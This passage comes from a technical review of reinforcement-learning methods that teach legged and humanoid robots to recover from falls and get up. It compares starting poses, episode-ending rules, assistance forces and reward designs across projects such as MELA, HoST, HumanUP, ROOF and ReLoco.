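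Their counting rule would also work badly for falls. If every control step with the trunk on the floor counted as a collision, a budget of K = 2 would give a fallen robot one extra step, or a fiftieth of a second. A time allowance makes more sense, like the average of four seconds that Yang and colleagues give their tracker.

The steps after a failure also matter more for falls than for collisions. Wang and colleagues leave the first collision-free step after a collision out of the training data, because driving on after a collision isn't part of the task they test. For a robot that has to get up, the steps after a fall are the most valuable. The rewinding in *SEA-Nav* would have a similar drawback, because it would return a fallen robot to a moment when it was still on its feet. The robot would practice avoiding the fall but get no practice on the floor.

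In *Reset Dependence Is Embodied*, Qiu, Yang and Cygan (2026) provide direct evidence about falls. They used PPO to train 100 simulated bodies, designed by an evolutionary search, to move forward on flat ground. Normally, an episode ended when the torso dropped below 20% of its starting height. Removing this rule cut average reward by 45% for bodies that had evolved on flat ground, 28% for those that had evolved to push a box over rough ground, and 16% for those that had evolved only to cross rough ground.

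The test in that comparison still applied the 20% rule, which may have favored policies trained with it. Without the rule in the test, the losses were smaller, at 36, 15 and 5%. The policies still moved, but with slower gaits. Each was trained for only 5 million steps, so longer training might narrow the gap.

DeepMimic's walker lost almost nothing in a similar test, but it had a recording to copy. In Qiu and colleagues' results, taller bodies tended to lose more, which is a bad sign for humanoids, although these bodies were small and had ball-shaped torsos. A stricter rule that ended episodes at half the starting height also gave lower average rewards than the 20% rule, partly because it cut off some bodies during the short drop at the start of each episode.

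Delaying the reset isn't enough to teach a humanoid to get up from the floor. *KungfuAthleteBot* reports that with fallen starts and no delay, every episode ended after a single step. With a three-second delay, the robot still didn't stand up before the time ran out. It learned to get up and follow the recorded movement once the reward also covered its height and orientation, but training then took about 16,000 iterations, compared with 2,500 for following the movement alone.

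## A four-legged robot trained from nine starting poses

A team can also train walking and getting up separately, each with its own starting poses and ending rules, and then combine the two skills. Yang, Yuan and colleagues did this for Jueying, a 40 kg quadruped, in *Multi-expert learning of adaptive legged locomotion* (2020). They call their method MELA (Multi-Expert Learning Architecture).

### Separate rules for trotting and getting up

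Episodes for the trotting policy began in poses from the robot's factory-set trot. They ended when any body part other than a foot touched the ground, when the trunk tilted more than 90 degrees, or when time ran out.

For fall recovery, Yang and colleagues kept only the time limit, because a robot has to go through the forbidden states to learn how to get out of them. Each episode began in one of nine poses:

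- standing at normal height
- standing at full height with straight knees
- legs sprawled
- crouching
- kneeling
- lying on the back
- lying on the left side
- lying on the right side
- lying on the belly

The nine starting poses include crouching, kneeling and lying on the belly, which were chosen because they are unusual and difficult to recover from. The robot is lying down in only four of the nine. The standing starts train the policy to stay up, which it needs to do because the episode continues after the robot has risen.

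Each skill took about 1.25 million samples to learn, or 14 hours of robot time. The learning algorithm, soft actor-critic, keeps its last million samples, so a fall stays in the training data for up to 11 hours of robot time, unlike with PPO.

### Blending eight networks into one

In the second stage, Yang and colleagues made four copies of the recovery policy and four of the trotting policy. They call these eight networks experts. A separate gating network computes eight weights that add up to 1, and the software uses them to average the experts' internal parameters:

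W = Σ α_n W_n

where W_n stands for the parameters of expert n and α_n is its weight. The averaged network then computes the target joint angles. This happens 25 times a second, so the robot can shift gradually from one skill to another.

Training then adjusted the gating network and all eight experts together, and the copies specialized. For example, one was most active when the robot rolled off its back, and another when it turned left. The team had counted seven situations that each needed a separate skill, and added one spare expert. Using more than eight experts slowed training without improving the result.

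The researchers also tried averaging the experts' outputs instead of their parameters. That version got up and trotted forward about as well, but it was poor at steering to the right.

### Which endings applied to the combined policy

For the second stage, the team merged the two sets of starting states, so an episode could begin with the robot on its back or mid-trot. They don't state which ending rules applied. The three rules were for "locomotion related tasks", which could include the combined task of following a target. But if an episode started with the robot lying down, the contact rule would have ended it before the robot could get up, so the team presumably turned that rule off for at least those episodes.

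Two later projects by members of the same team are clearer about when episodes ended. *Embodied Agents in Real-World Robots* (Yuan, 2022) applied the method to ANYmal. Episodes for the walking skill ended if anything but a foot touched the ground or the body dropped below 0.25 meters. Episodes for the combined policy ended early only if the robot collided with itself. The robot earned reward for getting up if its body was lower than 0.4 meters or tilted more than 20 degrees, and for walking otherwise.

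In *Discovery of Skill Switching Criteria for Learning Agile Quadruped Locomotion*, Yu, Acero and colleagues (2025) trained their combined policy for the Unitree A1 in 10-second episodes that never ended early.

Yuan's project applied the strict rule only while the robot was learning to walk, so the policy had a working gait before falls entered the data. This order makes sense if data collected on the floor does the most harm early in training, as the DeepMimic and MuscleMimic results suggest.

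### Falls in simulation and on the real robot

In an 18-second run on a lab floor, the real Jueying followed a target that required long steps. Its motors reached their torque limits, a leg lagged behind, and the robot tripped three times. It was trotting again within a second each time, taking an average of 0.5 seconds to level its body and another 0.4 to resume the trot.

These were stumbles, since the body rolled by at most 27 degrees and pitched by at most 40. A test on grass is better evidence for merging the starting states, because the robot got up from a fallen pose, trotted until something knocked it over, then got up again and continued. The manufacturer's hand-written recovery routine took more than 12 seconds to stand the robot up, but that isn't comparable with the one-second recoveries from a stumble.

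In simulation, the robot also recovered after a 20 kg box hit it at 8 m/s, after it walked off a 1-meter cliff, and after its front or rear motors lost power for a second. It coped with a body 40% lighter or heavier than normal. None of these situations occurred in training, and Yang and colleagues give no success rates for them.

### ANYmal's three behaviors and a selector

*Robust Recovery Controller for a Quadrupedal Robot using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Hwangbo and Hutter, 2019) describes an earlier design for ANYmal. It uses three trained behavior policies and a fourth trained network, the selector, which picks one policy at a time instead of blending them.

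| Network | Starting states | Endings besides the time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Self-righting | Dropped from 0.5 m with random joint angles | None |
| Standing up | Similar drops with the body nearly upright | None |
| Walking | Random variations on the standing pose | A fall, or a joint beyond its limit |
| Selector | The starting states of a randomly chosen behavior | None |

The selector was trained last, after the three behaviors were fixed. It computes a probability for each behavior fifty times a second, and the robot runs the one the selector picks. The selector's training episodes continued after a fall, so it could learn the whole sequence from lying on the floor to walking.

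Lee and colleagues started the real ANYmal from 50 lying poses and disturbed it 50 times while it stood or walked. It fell more than 100 times in total and failed to recover three times, a success rate above 97%. With a sample of this size, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to over 8%.

Self-righting failed when a joint angle read 2π radians or more, which meant the joint had made at least one full turn. A full turn returns the leg to the same position, but the policy had rarely received such high readings in training, so an ordinary posture could be unfamiliar to it. Subtracting the full turns from the reading would fix this.

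The team had also written switching rules by hand, based on the body's tilt. These worked well enough for field use, but in one case they started the standing-up policy at a bad moment and the robot fell. Checking the joint angles first would have prevented that fall, but each fix like this requires another round of testing on the real robot. That is the main argument for training the selector.

### Hand-picked poses and dropped robots

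A short list of starting poses guarantees that the robot practices each one. If MELA's software picked all nine equally often, the robot began 11% of its recovery episodes on its back. The designer can also add poses that rarely come up by chance, such as kneeling.

The training data covers more than the nine poses, because the robot moves through others as it gets up. The real Jueying freed its legs when they were stuck under its body in a position that isn't one of the nine, between lying on its belly and lying on its side.

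The robot cannot become wedged against a wall or in a gap from any of the nine poses unless the scene contains an obstacle. None of the nine poses has tangled legs either, which the ANYmal drops are more likely to produce because they use random joint angles.

Solano and Quiroz (2025), in *Stand, Walk, Navigate*, used dropping much more extensively, letting a simulated quadruped with wheels on its legs fall from 1 to 2 meters to collect 100,000 starting poses. Their policy recovered in 93.4% of simulated trials on flat ground and 86.1% on ground with random steps, taking less than a second on average.

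We can't tell from these figures whether 100,000 poses work better than nine, because the robots and tests were different and none of the three projects compared the two methods on the same robot. Dropping the robot also biases the starting poses, since a tumbling robot tends to settle in its most stable resting positions.

Solano and Quiroz also ended each episode as soon as the robot had recovered. Their recovery policy therefore got little practice at staying up, and a separate driving policy had to take over.

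### When no behavior fits the state

The selector's three probabilities add up to 1, and so do MELA's eight weights. Neither design has an option to use none of the trained behaviors, so some mixture of them always runs, no matter how unfamiliar the state is.

ANYmal's standard software estimated body height partly from the feet, and the estimate drifted when the robot lay on the floor. Because of this error, the selector sometimes started the walking policy while the robot was still lying down. In one test, this made the robot jump up and hit itself.

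Lee and colleagues solved this by training another network to estimate the height from the body's orientation and the joint angles. Its estimates were accurate to within a centimeter, but the method assumes the robot is on flat ground. If someone lifted the robot with its legs extended, the network would probably still estimate a normal standing height, and the selector might start the walking policy while the robot was in the air.

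MELA's gating network would have a similar problem, because it receives the direction of gravity, the body's speed and rotation, and the target's position, but not height or foot contact. Neither team tested a lifted robot, so this is an inference from the inputs.

Switching between behaviors can also fail even when each works well alone. On the real A1, Yu and colleagues compared their combined policy with switching by hand between separately trained gaits. The robot failed when they switched from bounding to galloping, and sometimes its power protection shut it down. When it stayed on, they had to start the recovery policy by hand, which brought the robot to a standstill, and then switch again to make it trot. With the combined policy, the robot went straight from a fall into a trot.

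Switching policies works like a reset for the new policy, which has to start from whatever state the previous one left the robot in. If none of the new policy's training episodes began in such a state, it is operating outside its training data from the first step. A trained selector can learn to avoid switching at bad moments, so the A1 comparison is stronger evidence against manual switching than against the ANYmal design.

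Some safeguards work whatever state the robot is in. On the real Jueying, a filter removed most joint-command changes faster than 3 cycles per second, while the trot needed only 1.67. The filter would soften rapid thrashing but wouldn't prevent slow, wide swings, so Yang and colleagues also trained the policy to keep its target joint angles close to the measured ones, which keeps the torque low.

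A selector could also have a behavior that relaxes the joints when recovery takes too long. ANYmal got upright within five seconds from all 50 lying poses, so a robot that is still not upright after ten seconds is probably in a situation its training didn't cover.

### Recovery on stairs, beams and gaps

Lee and colleagues trained ANYmal's recovery policies only on flat ground and expected them to fail on steep or rough terrain. In *FR-Net*, Lu, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a robot to recover on such terrain, with ten levels of difficulty. Each episode started with the robot on its back and lasted 350 steps, or seven seconds, without early termination.

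The robot has no camera, so a separate network uses recent joint and motion readings to estimate which body parts are touching something and how the robot's mass is distributed. In simulation, a recovery counted as a success if the robot was stable and upright within five seconds and had moved less than a meter. At the hardest level, the robot succeeded in 69.5% of trials on rough ground, 64.1% on beams and 46.8% over gaps. Without the mass estimate, the success rate over gaps dropped to 35.5%. On the three easiest levels, every method tested succeeded more than 90% of the time.

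A movement that works on flat ground can be dangerous on stairs. If the robot pushes a leg against the vertical face of a step, its body rises and pitches, and it may roll down the staircase. Lu and colleagues therefore penalized horizontal forces at the knees. With this penalty, a real Unitree Go2 got up on stairs with a slope of 38.5 degrees, while a robot whose policy was trained without it tumbled down. The Go2 also recovered on grass, beams and gaps, though Lu and colleagues report no success rate for the real robot.

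## Humanoids trained to get up from the floor and from under an obstacle

A humanoid that has fallen often needs people to set it back on its feet. *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports that 26 of 46 trials at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest for disaster-response robots, included a fall, and that 25 of those falls required human help. Learned policies had been getting ANYmal, a four-legged robot, back up since 2019, but policies for larger humanoids took longer to develop. In February 2025, two teams each published a method that got a real Unitree G1 humanoid off the floor.

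### When every starting pose counts as a fall

A G1 lying on its back violates both the height limit and the tilt limit of Unitree's walking task, so an episode that starts there ends at the first check. By then the policy has issued only one command, which lasts a fiftieth of a second, while getting up takes about six seconds, or 300 commands. Training can therefore only optimize the reward from that one command. A bigger reward for standing wouldn't help, because the episode always ends before the robot can stand.

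Getting up is still hard to learn once those limits are removed. He et al. note that a walking robot gets feedback within a few tens of simulation steps on whether it is moving the right way, while a robot on the floor may have to tilt its torso down for seconds before it can rise. Getting up also has no regular left-right rhythm. The robot pushes off with whatever body part is touching the floor, so developers can't save computing time by simulating collisions for only a few parts.

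### HoST: four kinds of support and a helping pull

Huang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Humanoid Standing-up Control across Diverse Postures*, trained a G1 to stand up without any recorded motion to copy. Their system, HoST, varies the starting posture mainly by changing the robot's surroundings. The robot lies on flat ground or on a slope of up to 14 degrees, rests its trunk on a platform 20 to 92 centimeters high, or leans against a wall at one of many angles. The joint angles vary by only about 10%, plus or minus a tenth of a radian.

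An episode lasts 500 steps, or ten seconds, and the team specifies no failure condition that would end it sooner. The reward changes with the height of the pelvis instead:

- Below 0.45 meters, the robot has to right its body.
- From 0.45 to 0.65 meters, it has to rise, and it earns extra reward for upright shins and slow rotation.
- Above 0.65 meters, it has to stand still, level and at the target height.

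A robot that topples after standing up drops back into an earlier stage and can try again until the ten seconds are over.

The reward has 27 terms, which Huang and colleagues sort into four groups: the task itself, the style of movement, smoothness and effort, and behavior after standing up. Each group has its own critic. For every action, each critic supplies an advantage A_i, which measures how much better the action turned out than that critic had predicted. The software then combines them:

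A = Σ w_i (A_i − μ_i) / σ_i

where μ_i and σ_i are the average and the spread of A_i in the batch, and w_i is the group's weight. Dividing by the spread stops a group with large numbers from drowning out the others. With one critic for everything, the robot never stood up on any of the four terrains.

Getting from a fallen posture to a stable kneel is the hardest step to discover by chance, so Huang and colleagues apply an upward assistance force of 200 newtons to the robot's base. The force acts only while the trunk is nearly vertical, so the robot has to sit up by itself first. Each time the robot meets a target head height at the end of an episode, the force drops by 20 newtons, reaching zero after ten reductions.

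When trained without the pull, the robot never stood up from the ground, the wall or the slope, and it stood up in only 6.8% of attempts from the platform, where the trunk starts higher. Rewarding the policy for reaching unfamiliar states, a common alternative, worked from the platform but raised success on the ground only to 19.8%. A policy trained with the pull stood up unaided in 99.5% of simulated trials on the ground, 99.8% on the platform, 94.2% at the wall and 98.5% on the slope.

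On the real G1, Huang and colleagues ran five attempts in each of four matching scenes, and all 20 succeeded. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be as low as about 84%. The robot also got up outdoors on grass and stone and from leaning against a tree, but it sometimes failed there, for instance when it rose from a seat and hit its surroundings, which it has no camera to detect.

HoST doesn't use one policy for every lying position. Training on face-up and face-down poses together made the results worse, because the two need very different movements. The team was able to train for face-down starts separately, with stricter limits on the hips. The resulting policies also handled lying on the side without further tuning.

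### How much weight the pull takes off the feet

The upward pull is too weak to hold the robot off the ground, so it gives the policy little experience of being lifted. The G1 has a mass of 35 kg and weighs about 343 newtons. The full pull is 200 newtons, or 58% of that weight, and the ground carries the remaining 143 newtons. Training also varies the robot's mass, but even with 2 kg less in the trunk and every part 20% lighter, the robot would weigh about 255 newtons, which is still more than the pull.

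The pull alone therefore never raises the feet off the floor, but it does make a hop last longer. With 200 newtons of upward pull, the robot accelerates downward at 4.1 m/s² instead of 9.8, so a jump that starts at 1 m/s keeps it in the air for half a second instead of a fifth. A policy may well hop early in training, but such a hop is much shorter than the minutes a robot might spend hanging from a crane.

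The pull also stays the same at every height, unlike a rope, which goes slack when the robot rises and takes the whole weight when its legs give way. As the robot succeeds, training reduces the pull and tightens a limit on the robot's commands. The limit tightens in 38 steps, and the pull is gone after the first ten. Because PPO discards old data, the final policy comes from long practice with the robot's full weight on the ground.

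So the assistance force at most temporarily provides data on lightly loaded legs, as when an operator lowers a robot until its feet just touch the floor. Huang and colleagues rescaled the pull for the heavier H1. If they scaled it in proportion to mass, the pull on the 47 kg robot would be about 270 newtons, which is also too little to lift it.

*Unified Perceptive Fall Safety for Humanoids* (Azulay, Xu and colleagues, 2026) includes a little more time without support. Some episodes start with a short free fall, during which randomly chosen joints have no torque, before the policy takes control. This prepares the policy to take over in the middle of a fall, with the robot's limbs in odd positions. Like other drops, the fall ends on the floor after a moment.

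### HumanUP: find a fast motion, then slow it down

HumanUP, a system by He and colleagues, has one policy for rolling over from face down to face up and another for getting up from lying face up. A robot lying on its front runs the rolling policy first, then the getting-up policy. Each policy is trained in two rounds.

Stage I only has to find a motion that works. The robot starts in one standard lying pose, with some standing poses mixed in to speed up learning. Its collision shapes are simple. It earns reward for the height of its head and base, for every step on which the base rises, and for putting more force on its feet. Penalties for effort and jerky movement are weak. After about 5 billion simulation steps, the robot gets up in less than a second, which is too fast for real hardware.

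In Stage II, a new policy learns to follow that motion at an eighth of the speed, so it takes eight seconds. This divides the joint speeds by 8 and the accelerations by 64. But a slow robot can't rely on momentum to get through a pose where it would otherwise topple, so the new policy has to do more than replay the original motion. Slowing the motion by only a factor of 4 left large torques and joint speeds, and training didn't converge with a factor of 10.

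Stage II introduces the wide range of starting poses, along with rough and sloping ground and the robot's full collision shapes. To generate the poses, He et al. dropped the simulated robot from half a meter with random joint angles and let it settle for ten seconds. They collected 20,000 face-up and 20,000 face-down poses this way, and used half of each set for training and half for testing. They recorded each pose only after the robot had settled, so the policy's training data doesn't include the drop.

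HumanUP's reward includes an early-termination penalty of 500 points in Stage I and 50 in Stage II, before time scaling. The HumanUP paper doesn't state what triggers early termination. Lying on the floor can't be the trigger, because the robot starts each episode there.

The table gives success rates in simulation on poses that were not in the training set. Jitter measures how abruptly the commands change, and lower is better.

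| Version | Success from face up | Success from face down | Jitter from face up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full HumanUP | 95.3% | 92.1% | 0.56 |
| Simple collision shapes in Stage II | 94.0% | 89.6% | 0.71 |
| Same command for left and right | 84.6% | 67.1% | 0.97 |
| One starting pose in Stage II | 65.4% | 30.3% | 0.75 |
| Stage I only | 24.8% | 27.6% | 13.70 |
| Rewards from *Learning to Get Up* | 92.6% | 99.0% | 5.39 |

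Training from a single pose lowered performance by 30 percentage points when the robot started face up and by 60 when it started face down. This is the clearest measurement of how much varied starting poses help a robot get up, because the rest of the method stayed the same. The Stage I row is harder to interpret because that policy lacked both the slower motion and the varied poses.

In the table, the version with simple collision shapes does almost as well as the full version, but on the real robot it failed all five attempts on flat ground. He et al. attribute the failures to contacts that didn't happen where they had in simulation.

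The HumanUP tests on a real Unitree G1 covered six surfaces, from concrete to snow. The robot got up from its back in 78.3% of attempts, against 41.7% with the controller that Unitree supplies, and it took about 6 seconds instead of 11. Unitree's controller also can't handle a robot lying on its front. HumanUP has a second policy for rolling the robot from its front onto its back, which succeeded in 98.3% of attempts. If the two steps fail independently, a robot on its front should get up about 77% of the time.

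The robot struggled most on slopes and snow, where it got partway up before its feet slipped or landed badly. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *UniReLo*, later started more of their episodes in fallen poses from which the chance of getting up depends heavily on the terrain.

### Violent motions and the limits added in reply

Both teams found that a policy with few restrictions gets up violently. HoST without its limit on commands hits the ground hard and bounces. HumanUP's first stage throws the robot upright in under a second. An earlier animation project, *Learning to Get Up* (2022), dealt with this problem by first finding a get-up motion and then learning weaker and slower versions of it. When He and colleagues tried its rewards on a simulated G1, the robot got up but then kept jittering and jumping.

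Strong motors and a reward for height seem to be enough to make a robot move violently, even without varied starting poses. HumanUP's first stage began from a single lying pose and produced the most violent movements in the table. Adding varied poses to the second stage lowered the jitter from 0.75 to 0.56. Varied starting poses matter because they make getting up part of the task.

HoST's main remedy changes what a command means. In the walking policies described earlier, the network picks a target angle that can lie far from the joint's present angle. In HoST, it picks a step away from the present angle:

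target = q + β a, with a between −1 and 1

where q is the joint's angle, a is the network's output and β is the limit. In the PD controller, the spring part of the torque is then k_p β a. At the knee, where k_p is 200 newton-meters per radian in simulation, the spring can pull with at most 200 newton-meters at the initial β of 1. As the robot succeeds, β shrinks to 0.25, which lowers the maximum to 50.

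Without the limit, the robot still stood up in 98.8% of simulated trials on the ground. But its joint movements were more than three times as rough, it used 2.7 times as much energy, and its success rate on the slope fell from 98.5 to 82.4%. Keeping β at 0.25 from the start lowered the success rate at the wall from 94.2 to 84.6%. Strong movements are apparently necessary for learning to get up, though many of them can be dropped later.

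This limit holds in every state, including those that training never reached, because it is a fixed calculation between the network and the motors. Huang and colleagues don't discuss this advantage. If someone hung the robot from a crane and the network's output became extreme, the spring torque at the knee would still stay under its maximum. A penalty on torque doesn't guarantee this, because it only changes what the policy does in states that occur during training.

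To reduce oscillation, Huang and colleagues added a separate training term that penalizes the network when two neighboring states lead to very different commands. The term seemed almost unnecessary in simulation, where leaving it out lowered success on the ground from 99.5% to 92.3% and left it unchanged or slightly higher elsewhere. But without the term, the real G1 oscillated in every scene and stood up in only 11 of 20 attempts, and in none of the five on the slope.

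A motion can therefore count as a success in simulation and still be dangerous. One reason may be that the real motors deliver less torque than the simulated ones, as the joint speeds suggested. To make up for this, the team raised the real robot's knee stiffness to 275, which also raises the spring's maximum torque at β = 0.25 to about 69 newton-meters.

HumanUP uses penalties instead. Between the first and second stages, it increases the weight on overall torque 5,000-fold, the weight on exceeding torque limits 50-fold and the weight on joint speed tenfold. When all of these penalties were applied from the start, in a single stage, the robot never got up.

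The two projects thus arrived at the same order of training, with freedom first and limits later.

### Making room under a plate

A robot under a table can't use an ordinary get-up motion, because its torso would hit the tabletop. In *ROOF* (October 2026), the closest published case to a pinned robot, Lu and colleagues trained a G1 to make room for itself before standing up, in three stages.

The first stage takes place on open ground, and only 20% of its episodes start with the robot low on the floor. The rest start partway up or nearly standing, so the policy can practice the end of the movement before it can get that far unaided, much as mid-air starts help with a backflip. The second stage doubles the share of low starts to 40%. In the third stage, half of the scenes have a plate above the robot, and every episode with a plate starts low, which brings the stage's overall share of low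 starts to 70%.

Three quarters of the low poses come from recordings of people getting up. The rest are constructed poses on the back, belly and either side, with some random variation.

In the first stage of *ROOF*, an episode could end early because the robot was already standing or because its movement looked too unlike human motion, but not because it fell. Both rules were off in the later stages, so the robot had to stay up after rising.

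Half of the plates can move only up and down, and the other half are loose. Getting out from under either kind takes a long series of movements before any reward for standing arrives, so Lu and colleagues added a reward for making room. Seen from above, the software draws a box around the plate and around each of the robot's 29 collision shapes. For a shape that overlaps the plate, it computes

d_i = min(o_ix, o_iy)

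where o_ix and o_iy are the distances the shape would have to move along each horizontal axis to get clear. If a forearm could get clear by moving 20 centimeters sideways or 35 centimeters lengthwise, d_i is 20 centimeters. The total D is the sum over all shapes.

The robot earns this reward only when D falls below its lowest value so far in the episode. Otherwise it could collect reward forever by sliding in and out. D also falls when the robot pushes the plate away, so either solution can earn the reward. The robot must also have touched the plate, have its head below 0.9 meters and be supporting its body with a hand. The software uses the plate's position only during training. The finished policy receives joint angles and speeds, the body's rotation and tilt, and its own last command.

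Lu and colleagues compared their policy with HoST and HumanUP without retraining either one. A trial counted as a success if the robot stood up within 20 seconds and stayed up for three seconds. The loose plates weighed 6 to 18 kg, and the plate that could only be lifted weighed 6 kg.

| Policy | Plates in training | Open ground | Plate that only lifts | Loose plate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HoST | no | 98.7% | 59.8% | 80.9% |
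| HumanUP | no | 97.6% | 34.4% | 74.4% |
| *ROOF* without the reward for making room | yes | not listed | 18.9% | 83.0% |
| *ROOF* | yes | 100% | 88.5% | 98.6% |

HoST and HumanUP do surprisingly well for policies trained without a plate. A loose plate slides off when the robot pushes upward, and a 6 kg plate is light enough to lift. The test requires only that the robot stand, so the robot may pass with the plate still touching it.

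The third row matters most for training data. That policy practiced under plates in half of its scenes and still did far worse than HoST under the plate that only lifts. Its training data included being under an obstacle, but the remaining reward gave it too little guidance on what to do there. Because the policy and HoST differ in many other ways, the clean comparison is between the last two rows, where the reward for making room raised success from 18.9% to 88.5%.

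### Straining against something that doesn't move

A trapped robot can damage itself or its surroundings by pushing against an obstacle that won't give way. Lu and colleagues added two penalties to discourage this, one for contact forces above 300 newtons on the plate and one for a joint that applies high torque for some time while hardly moving.

They then measured how long the most heavily loaded joint spent above 70% of its torque limit while almost still. In the worst 5% of trials, this lasted at least 16.0 seconds out of 23 with the second cost and 21.3 seconds without it. Even 16 seconds at that load can overheat a motor. The measurement includes failed trials, which probably account for many of the worst cases.

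Robots can also overheat when they get up in the open. He et al. found that Unitree's get-up controller heated the G1's arm motors considerably because it lifts the torso with the arms. Their own policy puts more of the load on the legs, whose motors are more than three times as strong.

### Tables, boards and a ladder

Lu and colleagues tested a real G1 in seven arrangements of obstacles, most of them very different from the training plates, and on open ground for comparison.

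| Scene | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Open ground | 20 of 20 | 100% |
| Single loose board | 10 of 13 | 77% |
| Table | 27 of 35 | 77% |
| Equipment case | 12 of 16 | 75% |
| Long wooden box | 12 of 14 | 86% |
| Block with loose planks | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| Pile of timber | 19 of 33 | 58% |
| Ladder under a board | 7 of 29 | 24% |
| All obstacles | 95 of 150 | 63% |

The table result is the most encouraging because the robot could neither lift nor slide the table. In the recovery that Lu and colleagues illustrate, the robot rolled out past an edge and then stood up. The loose board is closer to the training scenes, but the robot's success rate with it was about 20 percentage points lower than with loose plates in simulation. With only 13 attempts, part of that gap could be chance.

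The method's limits were clearest with the ladder. As the robot pushed upward, an arm sometimes slipped between two rungs and a rung hooked the forearm. The robot then either lifted the ladder along with its arm or stalled with its shoulder and elbow stuck. Limbs also became wedged in the timber. The obstacle in training was a flat plate, which has no gaps to catch an arm. The policy also has no input for where the robot is touching something, so it can't easily distinguish a hooked arm from a heavy one.

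### Caught limbs and heavy loads

Robots outdoors get caught in similar ways. *ForEnt* (2026), a dataset of quadruped recordings covering 1.7 kilometers of walking at eight forest sites, describes four causes of entrapment. Vines caught a leg, most often at the knee; a swinging leg struck a log; feet sank into soft ground; or the robot's body came to rest on a log or thick branch, which lifted the legs partly off the ground and left them without traction.

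A quadruped stuck on a log, like a robot on a hoist, has its body held up and its legs pushing against little or nothing. So a robot's legs can be unloaded for a long time even if it is never hoisted. The recordings could help developers decide which entrapments to simulate, but they don't by themselves train a policy to get free.

None of the humanoid systems above trains with a trapped hand or foot. A developer could add this by tying a simulated limb to the ground for part of an episode. The right response would depend on how the limb is caught. For example, a foot under a root may come free if the robot moves it backward, but pulling harder upward makes things worse. Lu and colleagues suggest training with several objects at once and adding touch sensors or cameras.

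Heavy loads are also missing from training. The plates in *ROOF* presumably rest on the robot, since no other support is described, so that policy has practiced with light loads. HoST's real G1 stood up with an extra 10 kg in all three attempts and with 12 kg in two of three, although training had added at most 5 kg to the trunk. A beam that the robot can't shift at all is a different problem, because the robot can't stand up whatever movements it tries.

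In that case, the safest action may be to relax the joints and wait for help. HoST and HumanUP reward height and an upright body, so a policy gains little by stopping. The stalling penalty in *ROOF* discourages fruitless pushing, but all of its training plates can move, so the policy never trains under a load where it should give up.

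## One policy for walking and getting up

HoST and HumanUP train a humanoid to get up but not to walk. A robot that falls while working needs both skills, and switching between separate policies can fail, as it did on the A1. Several teams have therefore trained a single network to walk and get up.

Walking and getting up call for conflicting rewards. In *ReLoco* (Fu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the walking reward for the humanoid Tiangong 3.0 deducts one point for each body part, other than the feet, that touches something. Following the commanded speed perfectly earns 1.2 points. The penalty suits walking, but a robot can't get off the floor without using its hands, elbows or knees.

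The usual tradeoff over when to end an episode also applies here. Continuing after a fall fills the early data with time on the floor, but ending the episode there gives the robot no practice at getting up.

### ASE: a tenth of the episodes start with a fall

Peng, who had led the work on DeepMimic, developed *ASE* (2022), an animation project, with new colleagues. They taught one simulated humanoid, armed with a sword and shield, to move in the style of 187 recordings of walking, running and fighting. As a simple compromise, they gave each episode a 10% chance of starting in a fallen pose, which they produced by dropping the character from random heights at random angles.

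The reward came partly from a discriminator, a second network that learns to distinguish short snippets of the policy's movement from snippets of the recordings. The reward is higher when the discriminator classifies the policy's movement as a recording. Researchers call this an adversarial motion prior. Unlike DeepMimic's reward, this one doesn't require the character to match a particular point in a recording, so it can also score a character that has just fallen over.

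In 500 trials, the researchers pushed the character with 500 to 1,000 newtons for half a second. It recovered from every fall, in 0.31 seconds on average and 4.1 seconds at most, although none of the recordings showed anyone getting up. The average is short partly because any ground contact other than the feet counted as a fall, even a hand put down during a stumble. Some recoveries involved implausibly energetic spins and flips.

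There was no comparison run without the fallen starts, so we can't tell how much they hurt the other movements, if at all. Training also used more than 10 billion samples, or about ten years of simulated time, which may have been plenty for every skill.

### ReLoco: posture decides which reward applies

A single discriminator trained on all the recordings may reward a robot for the wrong kind of movement. Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Walking, Running, and Recovery for Humanoids via State-Dependent Adversarial Motion Priors*, argue that it mixes up walking and recovery and makes both worse. They trained a G1 with two discriminators, one for recovery and one for walking and running, and the robot's tilt θ determined which one was used at each time step. They say the switch happens at about 37 degrees, but their formula, 1 − cos θ > 0.6, puts it at about 66. Their policy got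 a real G1 up from its back and its front and then made it walk and run, but they report no success rates.

Fu and colleagues developed this idea further and tested it much more thoroughly. Their software treats the robot as upright if its torso is at least 0.9 meters high and tilted by less than about 46 degrees. Unitree's G1 walking task ends the episode at almost exactly the same tilt, whereas ReLoco changes the reward instead.

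An upright robot earns reward for following speed commands and loses points for touching things with anything but its feet. A robot that isn't upright earns reward for raising its torso and loses points for rising faster than 1.1 m/s. Penalties for torque and abrupt commands apply in both cases.

The posture label also selects which recordings the discriminator uses for comparison and which of its two outputs scores the movement. The style reward is proportional to

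max(0, 1 − (D − 1)² / 4)

where D is the discriminator's output. Training pushes D toward 1 for recordings and toward −1 for the policy's own movements, so the reward runs from 0 for an obvious imitation to 1 for a perfect one. Only the critic and the discriminator receive the label. The policy has to work out from its ordinary sensor readings whether to walk or get up.

Fu and colleagues rescale the advantages of upright and non-upright samples separately so that neither kind dominates an update. HoST does much the same for its four groups of rewards.

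#### How falls enter the data

Half of the simulated robots start in a random frame of a get-up recording, anywhere from lying down to nearly standing. The other half start in a frame from the full library, which also includes get-up movements. Each robot takes on the pose and speeds in its frame, so it may start mid-movement.

Every 15 to 20 seconds, the simulator also shoves the robot, changing its speed by up to 5 m/s forward or backward and 3 m/s sideways, compared with a limit of 1 m/s in legged_gym. Shoves this strong can knock the robot down, which adds falls to the training data that aren't in any recording.

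Fu and colleagues list a penalty of 200 for early termination but don't define the condition that triggers it. As in HumanUP, lying down can't be the trigger. Scaled by the length of a time step, the penalty is 4 points, which equals 200 steps of the full height reward.

While the robot is not upright, an assistance force of 400 newtons, or 63% of the robot's weight, pulls its head upward. Once the robot gets up in more than 80% of attempts, the force drops by 20 newtons at each reset from a fallen state until it reaches zero.

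The pull sped up training but wasn't essential. With it, the robot ended up succeeding in 95.5% of attempts, and the force had faded to zero after about 1,900 training iterations. Without it, success first passed 80% after about 16,900 iterations and ended at 91.5%. An initial pull of 600 newtons gave 92.0%. These are single runs, so the differences in final success may be chance, but the delay of 15,000 iterations probably isn't.

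#### What the comparisons isolate

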